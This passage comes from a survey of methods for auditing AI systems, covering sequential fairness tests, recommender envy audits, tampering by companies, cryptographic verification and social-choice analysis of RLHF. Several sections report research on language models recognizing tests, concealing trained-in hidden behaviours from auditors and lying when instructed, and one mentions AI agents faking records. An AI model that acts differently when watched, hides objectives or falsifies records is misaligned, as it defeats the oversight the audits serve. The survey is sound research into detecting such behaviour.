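The company could freeze the model until the audit ends, but a comprehensive audit can take months. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose that the company tell the auditor which family of models it may switch to. The auditor then estimates the current gap and identifies which models in that family would preserve it. They prove that an auditor can find all such models, to within a chosen error, when the family is finite. The company could then switch to one of these models without a new audit of the gap, though the new model could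 still treat individual applicants quite differently than the old one did.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that auditors should monitor systems throughout their use, since users and data change as well as models. But an auditor who repeats an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each new batch of data will eventually flag a fair system as unfair.

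### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

In sequential testing, the auditor examines the evidence as it arrives and may stop at any point, under rules that account for the repeated looks. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, base such a test on an imaginary gambler who suspects that the system is unfair. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. At each step, the auditor observes the system's decisions about one person from each group, Y₀ and Y₁, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. The gambler's wealth then changes as follows:

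new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁)).

The bet λ lies between −½ and ½, and the gambler must choose it before seeing the decisions. With λ = 0.3, wealth rises from 1 to 1.3 if the system approves the first person and refuses the second. It falls to 0.7 in the opposite case and does not change if both get the same decision.

If the groups have equal approval rates, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, so the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and declare the system unfair when wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole audit.

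Large gaps take fewer queries to detect. If the true approval rates are 60% and 40%, a constant bet of 0.3 brings wealth to 20 after about 80 pairs on average. If they are 51% and 49%, even the best constant bet takes about 7,500 pairs. The auditor doesn't know the best bet in advance, so the method adjusts the bet, λ, based on earlier results.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with an ordinary test that they repeated on successive batches of credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction for repetition, the ordinary test sometimes stopped sooner but produced a great many false alarms. With a correction, it was usually slower than the betting test. The betting test also kept false alarms within its limit when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps.

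This test can reject fairness but never confirm it. If there is no gap, the auditor keeps querying until the budget runs out and can then report only that the evidence was insufficient. A version for regulators who tolerate small gaps has the same limitation, and it also needs many queries when the true gap is just above the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, detecting a gap of 6 points takes roughly as many queries as detecting a gap of 1 point with no tolerance.

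In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026), the auditor can accept a system as well as reject it. After each query, the auditor finds the pair of approval rates that best fits the data among pairs at most 5 points apart, and the pair that best fits among those further apart. The audit ends when one pair fits sufficiently better than the other, the auditor reaches 4,000 queries, or the cases run out.

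They tested models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, using the Adult and ACS census datasets. One criterion was demographic parity between men and women. The other was equal opportunity, which requires the model to correctly identify the same share of high earners in both groups.

| Dataset and criterion | True gap (points) | Average queries, decisions only | Verdicts, decisions only | Average queries, raw scores |
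|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 | 191 | All reject | 77 |
| ACS, demographic parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% reject, 25% inconclusive | 708 |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% accept, 30% inconclusive | 3,329 |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% reject, 80% inconclusive | 2,512 |

The last column gives the number of queries needed when the auditor sees the model's raw numerical scores. Access to scores greatly reduced that number for demographic parity audits but did not consistently reduce it for equal opportunity audits. It also changes what the auditor is testing, because the audit then measures a gap in average scores rather than a gap in decisions.

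Using decisions alone, the sequential test seldom gave a wrong verdict, although it rejected one compliant model in 10% of runs. Its stopping thresholds provide no exact guarantee about errors. A test that used the whole query budget was right in at least 95% of runs in every setting, so an auditor who stops early saves queries but risks having no verdict.

Passing one criterion is also weak evidence of passing another. One model trained for demographic parity on the Adult data had a demographic parity gap of only 0.4 points but an equal opportunity gap of 32 points.

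### Auditing a recommender system for envy

*Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) combines sampling with early stopping to test whether a recommender system is envy-free, meaning that no user would prefer another user's recommendations to their own.

Each user m has a policy πᵐ, which gives the probability of each recommendation in a given context, such as after a particular song. Let uᵐ(πⁿ) be the average satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, that user m would get from user n's policy. The system is envy-free to within ε if

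uᵐ(πⁿ) ≤ uᵐ(πᵐ) + ε for all users m and n.

Both sides of the formula use m's own tastes, so the auditor never has to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Two users can fairly receive completely different job adverts if neither would prefer the other's. By contrast, requiring all users to be equally satisfied can lower some users' satisfaction without raising anyone else's. In a simulation with music-listening data, pushing towards equal satisfaction cut total satisfaction by about 10% and left 61% of users with envy of more than 0.05.

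An auditor cannot tell from past records whether a user is envious, because the records don't show how the user would have reacted to other people's recommendations. The auditor must be able to replace some of a user's recommendations with ones that another user would have received in the same context. This goes beyond black-box access and requires the company's cooperation, as well as attention to privacy and the ethics of experimenting on users.

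For one user, the audit works as follows:

1. Select a set of other users' policies to try, and keep a running estimate of the user's satisfaction with each, with upper and lower confidence limits. Do the same for the user's own policy.
2. Pick one of the other policies still under consideration, for example at random, show the user a recommendation from it, and record the response.
3. Show the user's own recommendation instead if the estimate for their own policy is less precise than the estimate for some other policy, or if the experiment could push average satisfaction below a set share of its normal level.
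4. Drop any policy that is confidently no more than ε better than the user's own.
5. Report envy if some policy is confidently better than the user's own. Report no envy beyond ε if no policies remain.

The auditor therefore spends little time on policies the user clearly dislikes and more on close competitors. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the verdict is correct and the user's average satisfaction stays above the set level throughout. If the best alternative is better by less than ε, either verdict counts as correct, so that the audit does not run indefinitely when two policies are almost equally good.

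Testing every user against every other would take about 4 million pairings on a platform with 2,000 users. Do and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. A user counts as envious only if more than a share γ of other users have policies that would be better for that user by more than ε. The system passes if at most a share λ of users are envious.

With γ and λ both at 10%, ε at 0.05 and 95% confidence, the auditor needs 41 random users and 75 random policies for each user, regardless of the platform's size. If more than 10% of users were envious, a random sample of 41 would have less than a 1.4% chance of including none of them. If a user envied more than 10% of the others, 75 random policies would almost certainly include one that the user envied. Each of the 3,075 user-policy pairs can still take many recommendations to resolve.

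The resulting guarantee is weak for small minorities. Suppose the system serves 2% of users badly and everyone else well. A random sample of 41 users would include nobody from that minority about 44% of the time, so the system could pass. To protect a known minority, the auditor would have to sample its members separately.

Envy-freeness also permits empty compliance. The simplest model in Do and colleagues' simulations gave everyone the same popular recommendations and so produced no envy.

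The audit was tested on simulated preferences built from real music and film data, on the assumption that neither the users' tastes nor the system's policies changed during the audit. That assumption is reasonable if the audit finishes within days and such changes take weeks, but a strict limit on lost satisfaction can make the audit much longer.

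## What can an auditor verify if the company may alter the evidence?

The limits in the previous section hold only if the system that answers the auditor is the one that serves everyone else. Suppose a system breaks an axiom in 5% of real cases, but a corrected version answers the auditor. The auditor could see no violations in 3,000 trials, report a violation rate below 0.1%, and be wrong by a factor of 50. More queries would not help, because they would all go to the corrected version.

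### Why a system may behave differently under audit

A company usually knows when it is being audited, and often knows which queries are part of the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching adverts. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the scams it found. The regulators' searches therefore revealed little about the adverts they had not searched for.

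*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) reports that during the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found differences between the data from TikTok's official interface and what its users saw. An auditor who notices such a difference may be unable to tell whether it is deliberate or the result of a technical fault.

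A model may also recognize a test without the company's help. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

AUROC measures how well a detector separates test records from real ones. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen test record a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real record, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three test records score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two real ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the test record has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

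The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models did better than older ones in each of the three commercial families. This shows that models can distinguish tests from real use when asked, but not that they act on the distinction unprompted. The risk that they do matters for multi-profile axioms because their tests look unnatural. Few real users ask the same question ten times, each time with a different stakeholder's preferences missing.

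### Three experiments on access, data and computing power

Auditors often ask for more access to a model, but companies resist because access could expose trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues tested whether more data or more computing power could make up for limited access.

Their simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and predicts the answer to the audit question. They varied three resources:

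- access, from the model's final output, to the numerical scores behind it, to the values in the model's hidden layers (its intermediate calculations), starting with the layer nearest the output;
- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts;
- computing power, meaning the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

The researchers trained and tested probes 64 times at each combination of resources, then drew curves through the combinations that worked equally well. If little access with plenty of data works as well as more access with less data, the auditor can trade one for the other.

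| Task | Models audited | Data | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect when the company reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

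For the fairness gap, data and computing power mattered more than access. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs. The same should be true of most axioms.

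Swapped answers were much harder to detect, because a plausible "yes" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. A probe that saw only the predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its size or how many queries it had.

Access to the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains details of the input that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

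Even with all these layers, the average AUROC is only about 0.69. That score could justify further investigation, but not an accusation. The simulated company also handed over genuine internal values from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking convincing values for many layers would be harder than faking an output, but they did not test this.

The lie-detection task used transcripts in which users asked language models whether statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. Most of the gain came from the first hidden layer revealed, the one nearest the output, which raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

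| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

On average, 30 times as much data did not quite make up for one missing layer, but the results varied by language model. With only the text of the replies, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. For Mistral, more data could replace hidden layers. A regulator who set access rules after studying one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

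The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one unfamiliar setting, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. More training data often made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie, perhaps because they became too specialized. An auditor seldom knows in advance how a system might lie, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how such a probe would perform in practice.

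The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features and used synthetic data. Goyal and colleagues also trained those probes on more than 1,000 similar models for which they knew the correct answers, but a real auditor would not have such a collection. The results are more useful for showing which resource matters for which task than for predicting an auditor's error rate.

### How much can a company hide?

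A company could also answer every query honestly and then change the model after the audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They assume the new model must repeat the old one's answers to the audited queries, since the auditor could check those again.

They prove that if the company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing queries protects against such a change better than random sampling. With such a model, the decision about one applicant reveals nothing about how the model will treat any other. Knowing the type of model therefore no longer reduces the number of queries an auditor needs, as Yan and Zhang showed it does for simple models.

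Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage such a change could do. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the demographic parity gap, B the number of people the auditor can check, and s_max the size of the larger group. In the worst case, the gap can grow after the audit by at least

(N − B) / s_max,

or by nothing if B is larger than N.

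Suppose a lender approves half the applicants in each of two groups of 1,000. The gap would widen if the lender approved the 500 it refused in one group and refused the 500 it approved in the other, so N is 1,000. An auditor who checks 400 people holds at most 400 of those decisions in place. The gap can still grow by (1,000 − 400)/1,000, or 60 percentage points. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to check 1,000 people, half of all the applicants.

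That calculation lets the auditor pick the 400 most useful people. If the sample must instead have equal numbers from both groups and show a gap within 5 points of the true gap, the possible increase grows to 79 points.

These are worst cases, in which the company's model can treat every applicant as an exception and the auditor never tests anyone new. A later random sample would reveal a large change if the company could not recognize the new queries. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap grew by less than the formula allows.

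An auditor may also detect false answers if it knows some of the correct ones. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that this fails if the company knows what the auditor will compare its answers with, because the company can then always find answers that look both fair and honest. The auditor must therefore keep the comparison data private.

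For example, an auditor checking a system that decides which posts to remove might have 100 posts from each of two groups and know the correct decision for each. If the correct decisions would remove 30 posts from one group and 20 from the other, a company that reports equal removal rates must have got at least ten posts wrong. The auditor flags the company if it makes more errors than an honest system should.

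The detection rate depends on the number of queries and on the ratio of δ to τ. Here δ is the distance between the correct answers and the nearest fair ones, and τ is the amount of error the auditor allows. If δ is 0, the correct answers are already fair, so fair answers arouse no suspicion and the auditor detects nothing. If δ equals τ, detection is certain.

In experiments with census data and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. As the number of queries increased from 100 to 5,000, it eventually became impossible to hide a gap when the task was to recognize smiles, but it was still possible on the other tasks shown. The auditor could set a strict limit on errors in the smile task because good models make few of them.

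This method assumes that an honest company's answers are close to the correct ones, so an honest company that gave up some accuracy to achieve equal rates could look dishonest. The method also suits content moderation better than social choice, because there is no single correct set of five comments to read to a city council.

### Is black-box access insufficient?

Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that auditors needed more than black-box access, which only lets them send queries and see the outputs. Besides the problems of coverage and tampering, they noted that black-box auditors cannot separately study parts of a system, such as a filter that blocks some of the model's outputs. With white-box access, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, examine the internal causes of bad behaviour, and retrain the model to reveal dormant abilities. At the time, the publicly known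 voluntary outside audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access.

A 2025 auditing game supported their case. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the game, in which teams tried to find a language model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Since the successful team had both kinds of access, this comparison alone does not show which one made the difference.

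Newer evidence is more mixed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid confessing them. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
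|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Second-best black-box tool | 53.2% |
| Third-best black-box tool | 51.6% |

These three tools all used a second model to generate many varied prompts, and each beat every white-box tool. White-box tools helped with some of the easier models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. But one of them, which was meant to make the model more honest by altering its internal values, cut overall success to 22.3%.

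This suggests that more access does not automatically make an audit better, since the agent often failed to use a tool or could not interpret what it revealed. But the result only partly supports black-box audits, because some of the successful tools let the agent write the beginning of the model's reply or send text outside the usual chat format, which a public service may not allow. The result also comes from models that hid their own behaviour, with no company altering their answers.

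The 2024 argument holds only for some purposes. Black-box access can be enough to audit a property of the outputs, such as demographic parity, if the answers are honest, but it cannot establish that they are. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore overstates the reliability of black-box results when it describes them as guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice. An auditor needs extra access mainly to find out whether the tested system is the one in use.

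### Surprise queries

An auditor can make tampering harder by hiding from the company which answers it will check. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose that the auditor and the company first agree on a large set of cases. The company records its answers to all of them and commits to those answers so that it cannot change them later. The auditor then collects a random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing which ones are read.

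If the company knows which answers the auditor will read, it can change the verdict by falsifying a few of them. In an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, altering two answers is enough to hide a gap one percentage point above the limit. If the company does not know which answers will be read, it has to alter many more across the whole set.

The auditor still needs a way to catch false answers, so the sample includes check items. These are cases for which the auditor already knows the system's real answer, perhaps from using the public service. The test below uses 50 check items and assumes that the company tries to hide half of its gap.

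| Data and groups compared | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal reoffending, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Criminal reoffending, by gender | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection often nearly doubled, but it stayed tiny for hate speech. The gap there was small and one group made up only 8% of the cases, so altering a few answers was enough to hide the gap.

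The method adds little computing time. Retrieving an entry took about a thousandth of a second from the smallest database tested and under four seconds from the largest. However, the company knows the full set of cases and could treat them fairly while treating other cases differently, so the set must closely resemble real use.

For a participation test, the set could contain many questions, each asked with and without various stakeholders. The company would not know which pairs the auditor would compare, but it could easily tell that the set was for an audit.

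### Comparing answers with real use

The auditor can also compare the answers from the audit with what real users receive. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor who relies on a single source controlled by the company cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness threshold. A second source that the company does not control makes detection possible, even if the two sources do not match perfectly.

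Suppose the matching method is right 94.2% of the time and the auditor makes 127 comparisons. An honest company would produce about 7 mismatches by chance. If the company had altered 10% of the relevant answers, the auditor should expect about 19 mismatches. In an experiment with income data, 127 comparisons out of 750 total queries gave a 70% chance of detecting manipulation.

The auditor must measure the matching error without the company's help. Otherwise, the company could persuade the auditor to expect 19 mismatches, and the auditor would then mistake evidence of manipulation for matching error.

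Deployment logs are a useful second source only if the company cannot rewrite them. As a safeguard, users could keep copies of their results, or the company could give the auditor a daily hash of its logs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it would almost certainly change if the file were altered. The auditor cannot use it to check whether the entries were true when the company recorded them, which is a concern after AI agents faked some of the records in the Hugging Face incident.

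This remedy works best for single-profile axioms with a public outcome. If a council reads five comments aloud, everyone can hear which ones the system chose. An auditor who has independently asked participants what they approve of can then check justified representation without trusting the company. Testing the participation axiom still requires rerunning the system, so logs are not enough.

### Secure access to the model

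The auditor has to run the real system to test cases that never occur in real use. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any test on the model but not copy its weights. Auditors could work through a special interface or in a secure room at the company, legally bound to keep what they learn confidential.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running audits on secure hardware, which isolates a program even from the computer's owner. The company loads its model and the auditor loads the tests. The hardware runs the tests and signs a statement containing the results and fingerprints of the weights and code. The company does not see the test questions, and the auditor does not see the weights. With each answer, users can later receive a signed statement showing that the answer came from the audited model.

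That last step matters because, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out, ordinary tests cannot show which model a company is serving to users. When an audit checks an axiom, the fingerprint must cover more than the model's weights. If the university chatbot receives its stakeholders' preferences as written instructions, changing those instructions changes the social choice function even if the weights stay the same.

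Everyone has to trust the maker of the hardware. *AI Identity* (2026) also stresses that secure hardware faithfully runs whatever code it receives, so it cannot establish that the code's purpose is legitimate. A signed statement identifies the system, but the auditor must still test whether that system satisfies the axiom.

### Proofs that a certified model gave the answer

A zero-knowledge proof could provide similar evidence with less reliance on special hardware. It is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Here, the statement is that a particular model, given a particular input, produced a particular output. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this "verifiable inference". It works roughly as follows:

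1. The company publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which works like a fingerprint and does not reveal them.
2. The auditor or a user submits an input.
3. The company returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
4. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof.

*NanoZK* (2026) applies this to the worry that a provider might quietly replace a model with a cheaper one. Because each proof takes minutes to produce, the paper suggests using proofs for medical, legal or regulatory decisions, for later audits, or for a sample of answers.

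In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. It then proves how well the model scores on those texts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations that the benchmark covers takes 131 seconds, and checking the proof takes less than half a second. If each audit answer took that long to prove, 3,000 answers would take about four and a half days on the same machine. Proving answers at that speed would be practical for an audit, but not for every reply from a popular chatbot.

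Sampling can reduce the number of proofs the company must produce. The company would commit to its model and keep a fixed record of its answers to real users, and the auditor would later pick some at random and demand proofs. If 1% of the answers came from another model, about 300 random checks would give a 95% chance of including at least one answer for which the company could not produce a valid proof.

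A valid proof does not show why the company chose the model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers a company that trains many models and discloses only the one that suits it. Every answer the auditor receives can be genuine, and even retraining the chosen model from the same code and data will reveal nothing wrong. The auditor could detect the search only if the company registered its plans in advance and let the auditor compare them with the code and data.

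A proof also doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test, so a certified model can still behave well for the auditor and badly for users. The random checks on real answers help with this too, because the model gave those answers before anyone selected them for an audit. These checks are enough to test for Pareto efficiency or justified representation if the auditor can find out what people wanted. To test for participation or anonymity, the auditor must still create an altered case and hope that it looks ordinary. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how easily models recognize a test and reporting this with the audit results.

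## Can an auditor certify the training method instead of the outputs?

A mathematical proof can cover every profile, which no number of test queries can do in practice. For example, picking the k most approved items always gives a Pareto-efficient set, as shown earlier, so an auditor who has checked that the code follows this rule doesn't need to sample outputs to test for Pareto efficiency. Laboratories also follow a rule of sorts when they train a language model on many people's judgments. An auditor could try to certify that rule, but would have to show that the deployed model also has the rule's properties.

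### Human feedback as a vote

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The laboratory uses these choices to fit a reward model, which assigns a score r(a) to any answer a. The laboratory then trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores with choices:

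P(an annotator chooses a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance, and a lead of ln 2, about 0.69, gives a chance of two-thirds. The laboratory looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimizing

Σ n(a, b) × ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))),

where n(a, b) is the number of annotators who preferred a to b.

The formula treats disagreement between annotators as noise around one true quality. But annotators may disagree because they want different things, and then fitting the scores amounts to holding a vote, with the annotators as voters, the answers as options, and the ranking by score as the outcome. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) therefore evaluates the method by the axioms of social choice.

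If every answer can have its own score and annotators compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank answers as the Borda voting rule does, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) explain in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. In their example, five annotators give their favourite colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Across all head-to-head comparisons, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2. A model trained only to maximize the score would always answer "red", although three of the five annotators put blue first.

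The Borda rule satisfies Pareto efficiency, so an auditor could certify this idealized version of RLHF for that axiom. A real reward model, however, must also score answers that no annotator has seen. It calculates those scores from features of the text, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### When the reward reverses a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, where each answer is a list of numbers and the score is a weighted sum of them. This resembles the last step of a real reward model, in which a network has turned the text into numbers and a final layer weighs them. They consider two axioms:

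- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers a to b, a must score higher than b.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some set of weights can produce it, the method must return that ranking.

A small example shows how a linear reward can break both. Suppose answers differ only in depth and simplicity. Two annotators always choose the deeper answer and a third always chooses the simpler one. They judge 300 pairs in which one answer has one more point of depth and one less of simplicity, and 300 in which one answer has two more points of depth and one less of simplicity. The deeper answer gets two-thirds of the votes in both kinds of pair, so the Bradley–Terry formula calls for the same lead of 0.69 in both:

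(weight on depth) − (weight on simplicity) = 0.69

2 × (weight on depth) − (weight on simplicity) = 0.69

The only solution is a weight of 0 on depth and −0.69 on simplicity. If someone improves an answer by one point on each feature, all three annotators prefer the new version, but it scores 0.69 less than the old one. Adding three such pairs with unanimous votes only shrinks the deficit to about 0.35, and the new version doesn't score higher until there are eight.

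Ge and colleagues prove that the problem can arise even if every annotator ranks every answer. Their theorem covers Bradley–Terry and, under mild conditions, any other method that minimizes a convex penalty for disagreeing with annotators. (A penalty is convex if each further step in the wrong direction costs at least as much as the last.) The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take three answers that two groups of annotators rank in opposite orders. Any large gap between scores is costly, because one group disagrees with it, so the best weights stay within a limited range.
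2. Add a near-copy of each answer. One copy, c′, differs from its original, c, by a tiny amount that both groups like but that lowers the score under the weights from step 1.
3. As that difference shrinks, ranking c and c′ correctly does less and less to reduce the total penalty. The weights therefore stay close to those from step 1, and c scores higher than c′ against everyone's wishes.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof gives one group the wrong weights, but that the theorem still holds once the weights are corrected. An auditor who relies on a proof should have it checked, preferably by a computer.

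More flexible rewards do not solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. Both failures can occur with just three voters. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, if the features stay fixed.

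These theorems show that some data set leads to a violation, but a given laboratory's data may not. An auditor therefore cannot certify the method as a whole, though an individual reward model could still pass a test.

### Repairing the reward

Ge and colleagues also propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It first lists answers by how many others each beats in head-to-head votes. It then fills each place in the final ranking, from the top down, with the highest remaining answer on the list that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee assumes that a weighted sum of the features can express each annotator's full ranking. Ge and colleagues did not test the rule on real data.

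Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by adding a separate correction, called slack, to each answer's weighted sum. A linear program finds the smallest total slack that satisfies both axioms. If majority preferences form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, the program discards enough of them to break the cycle but keeps every unanimous preference.

The guarantee covers only answers in the training data, because a new answer has no slack of its own. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore designed a second program that also penalizes mistakes the weights make without slack. They tested those weights on data from the Habermas machine, in which five people ranked four statements for each of 500 questions.

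| Share of preferences reversed | Bradley–Terry weights | Weights from the second program |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All of these | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The improvement is large, but it was measured on the same preferences that the programs used for fitting. A close fit is not very surprising with 768 weights and only 2,000 statements, so an auditor would want the figures for new statements.

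Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary training method and change the data. They treat written principles as the voters, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which some laboratories use to guide comparisons. Pareto optimality matters more when the voters are a handful of principles than when they are hundreds of annotators, because the principles will all agree on a pair of answers far more often.

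They prove that linear rewards fitted with Bradley–Terry, or a similar penalty, satisfy Pareto optimality when there are at least two voters with different priorities and the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length. A comparison's direction is the mix of features in which its two answers differ, and its length is the size of that difference. In the example above, nearly all the data lay in two directions, so eight pairs in a third direction could correct the order. Pairwise majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions. The results are purely theoretical, so nobody yet knows how evenly a real data set must cover the directions.

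### Replacing the reward with probabilities

Two other proposals replace the single score with a target for how often the model should give each answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities that no other set beats on average in head-to-head votes. If one answer beats every other, it gets a probability of 1. In the colour example, blue beats red and green by three votes to two, so the model should always answer "blue".

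Nash learning from human feedback is an existing method that trains a model to produce answers that people prefer to any rival model's at least half the time. It provably leads to a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two answers pick either one equally often. Maximal lotteries also satisfy participation.

In the experiments, researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of the three colours. After RLHF it almost always answered "red", and after training with a Nash-type method it almost always answered "blue". When the researchers removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue, although no simulated person had changed their mind about red and blue. These results confirm the theory for one prompt with three one-word answers, but they do not measure how often violations occur in ordinary use.

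In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want the probability of each answer to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Their method finds each answer's worst head-to-head result and sets its probability in proportion to that result. In the colour example, blue's worst result is 60% of the vote, red's is 40%, against blue, and green's is zero, against red.

| Method | Red | Blue | Green |
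|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, maximizing reward alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Here the method matches the first choices exactly, but in general it only approximates them. It also satisfies Pareto efficiency. A group with a share w of the population cannot push its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences. The proofs assume that each person has a complete ranking and the data give the true split on every pair.

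Kim and colleagues measure proportionality by dividing each option's probability by the share of people who rank it first, then reporting the lowest ratio. With 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, their method scored 0.49, while RLHF and Nash learning both scored 0. But its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film in only 60% of comparisons, against 78% for RLHF. When they fine-tuned a language model to choose among ten colours, the ratio was only 0.09, so at least one colour appeared less than a tenth as often as its share of first-place rankings would justify.

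### From a certified rule to a trained model

All these proofs describe the result of an ideal calculation, and a deployed model differs from that result for several reasons. Training stops before it reaches the optimum. Laboratories usually also penalize the language model for drifting far from its original version, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that this leaves it somewhere between that version and the one that would maximize the reward. Later training or new instructions can change the model further. A reward model could therefore satisfy Pareto optimality while the chatbot trained on it gives answers that everyone likes less than an available alternative.

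Even a network that learns directly from a voting rule's results can lose the rule's properties, as the three designs tested in Hornischer and Terzopoulou's *Learning How to Vote with Principles* did. Plurality always satisfies neutrality (equal treatment of the options), but one network that reproduced plurality's winners in about 95% of profiles satisfied neutrality in only about 80%.

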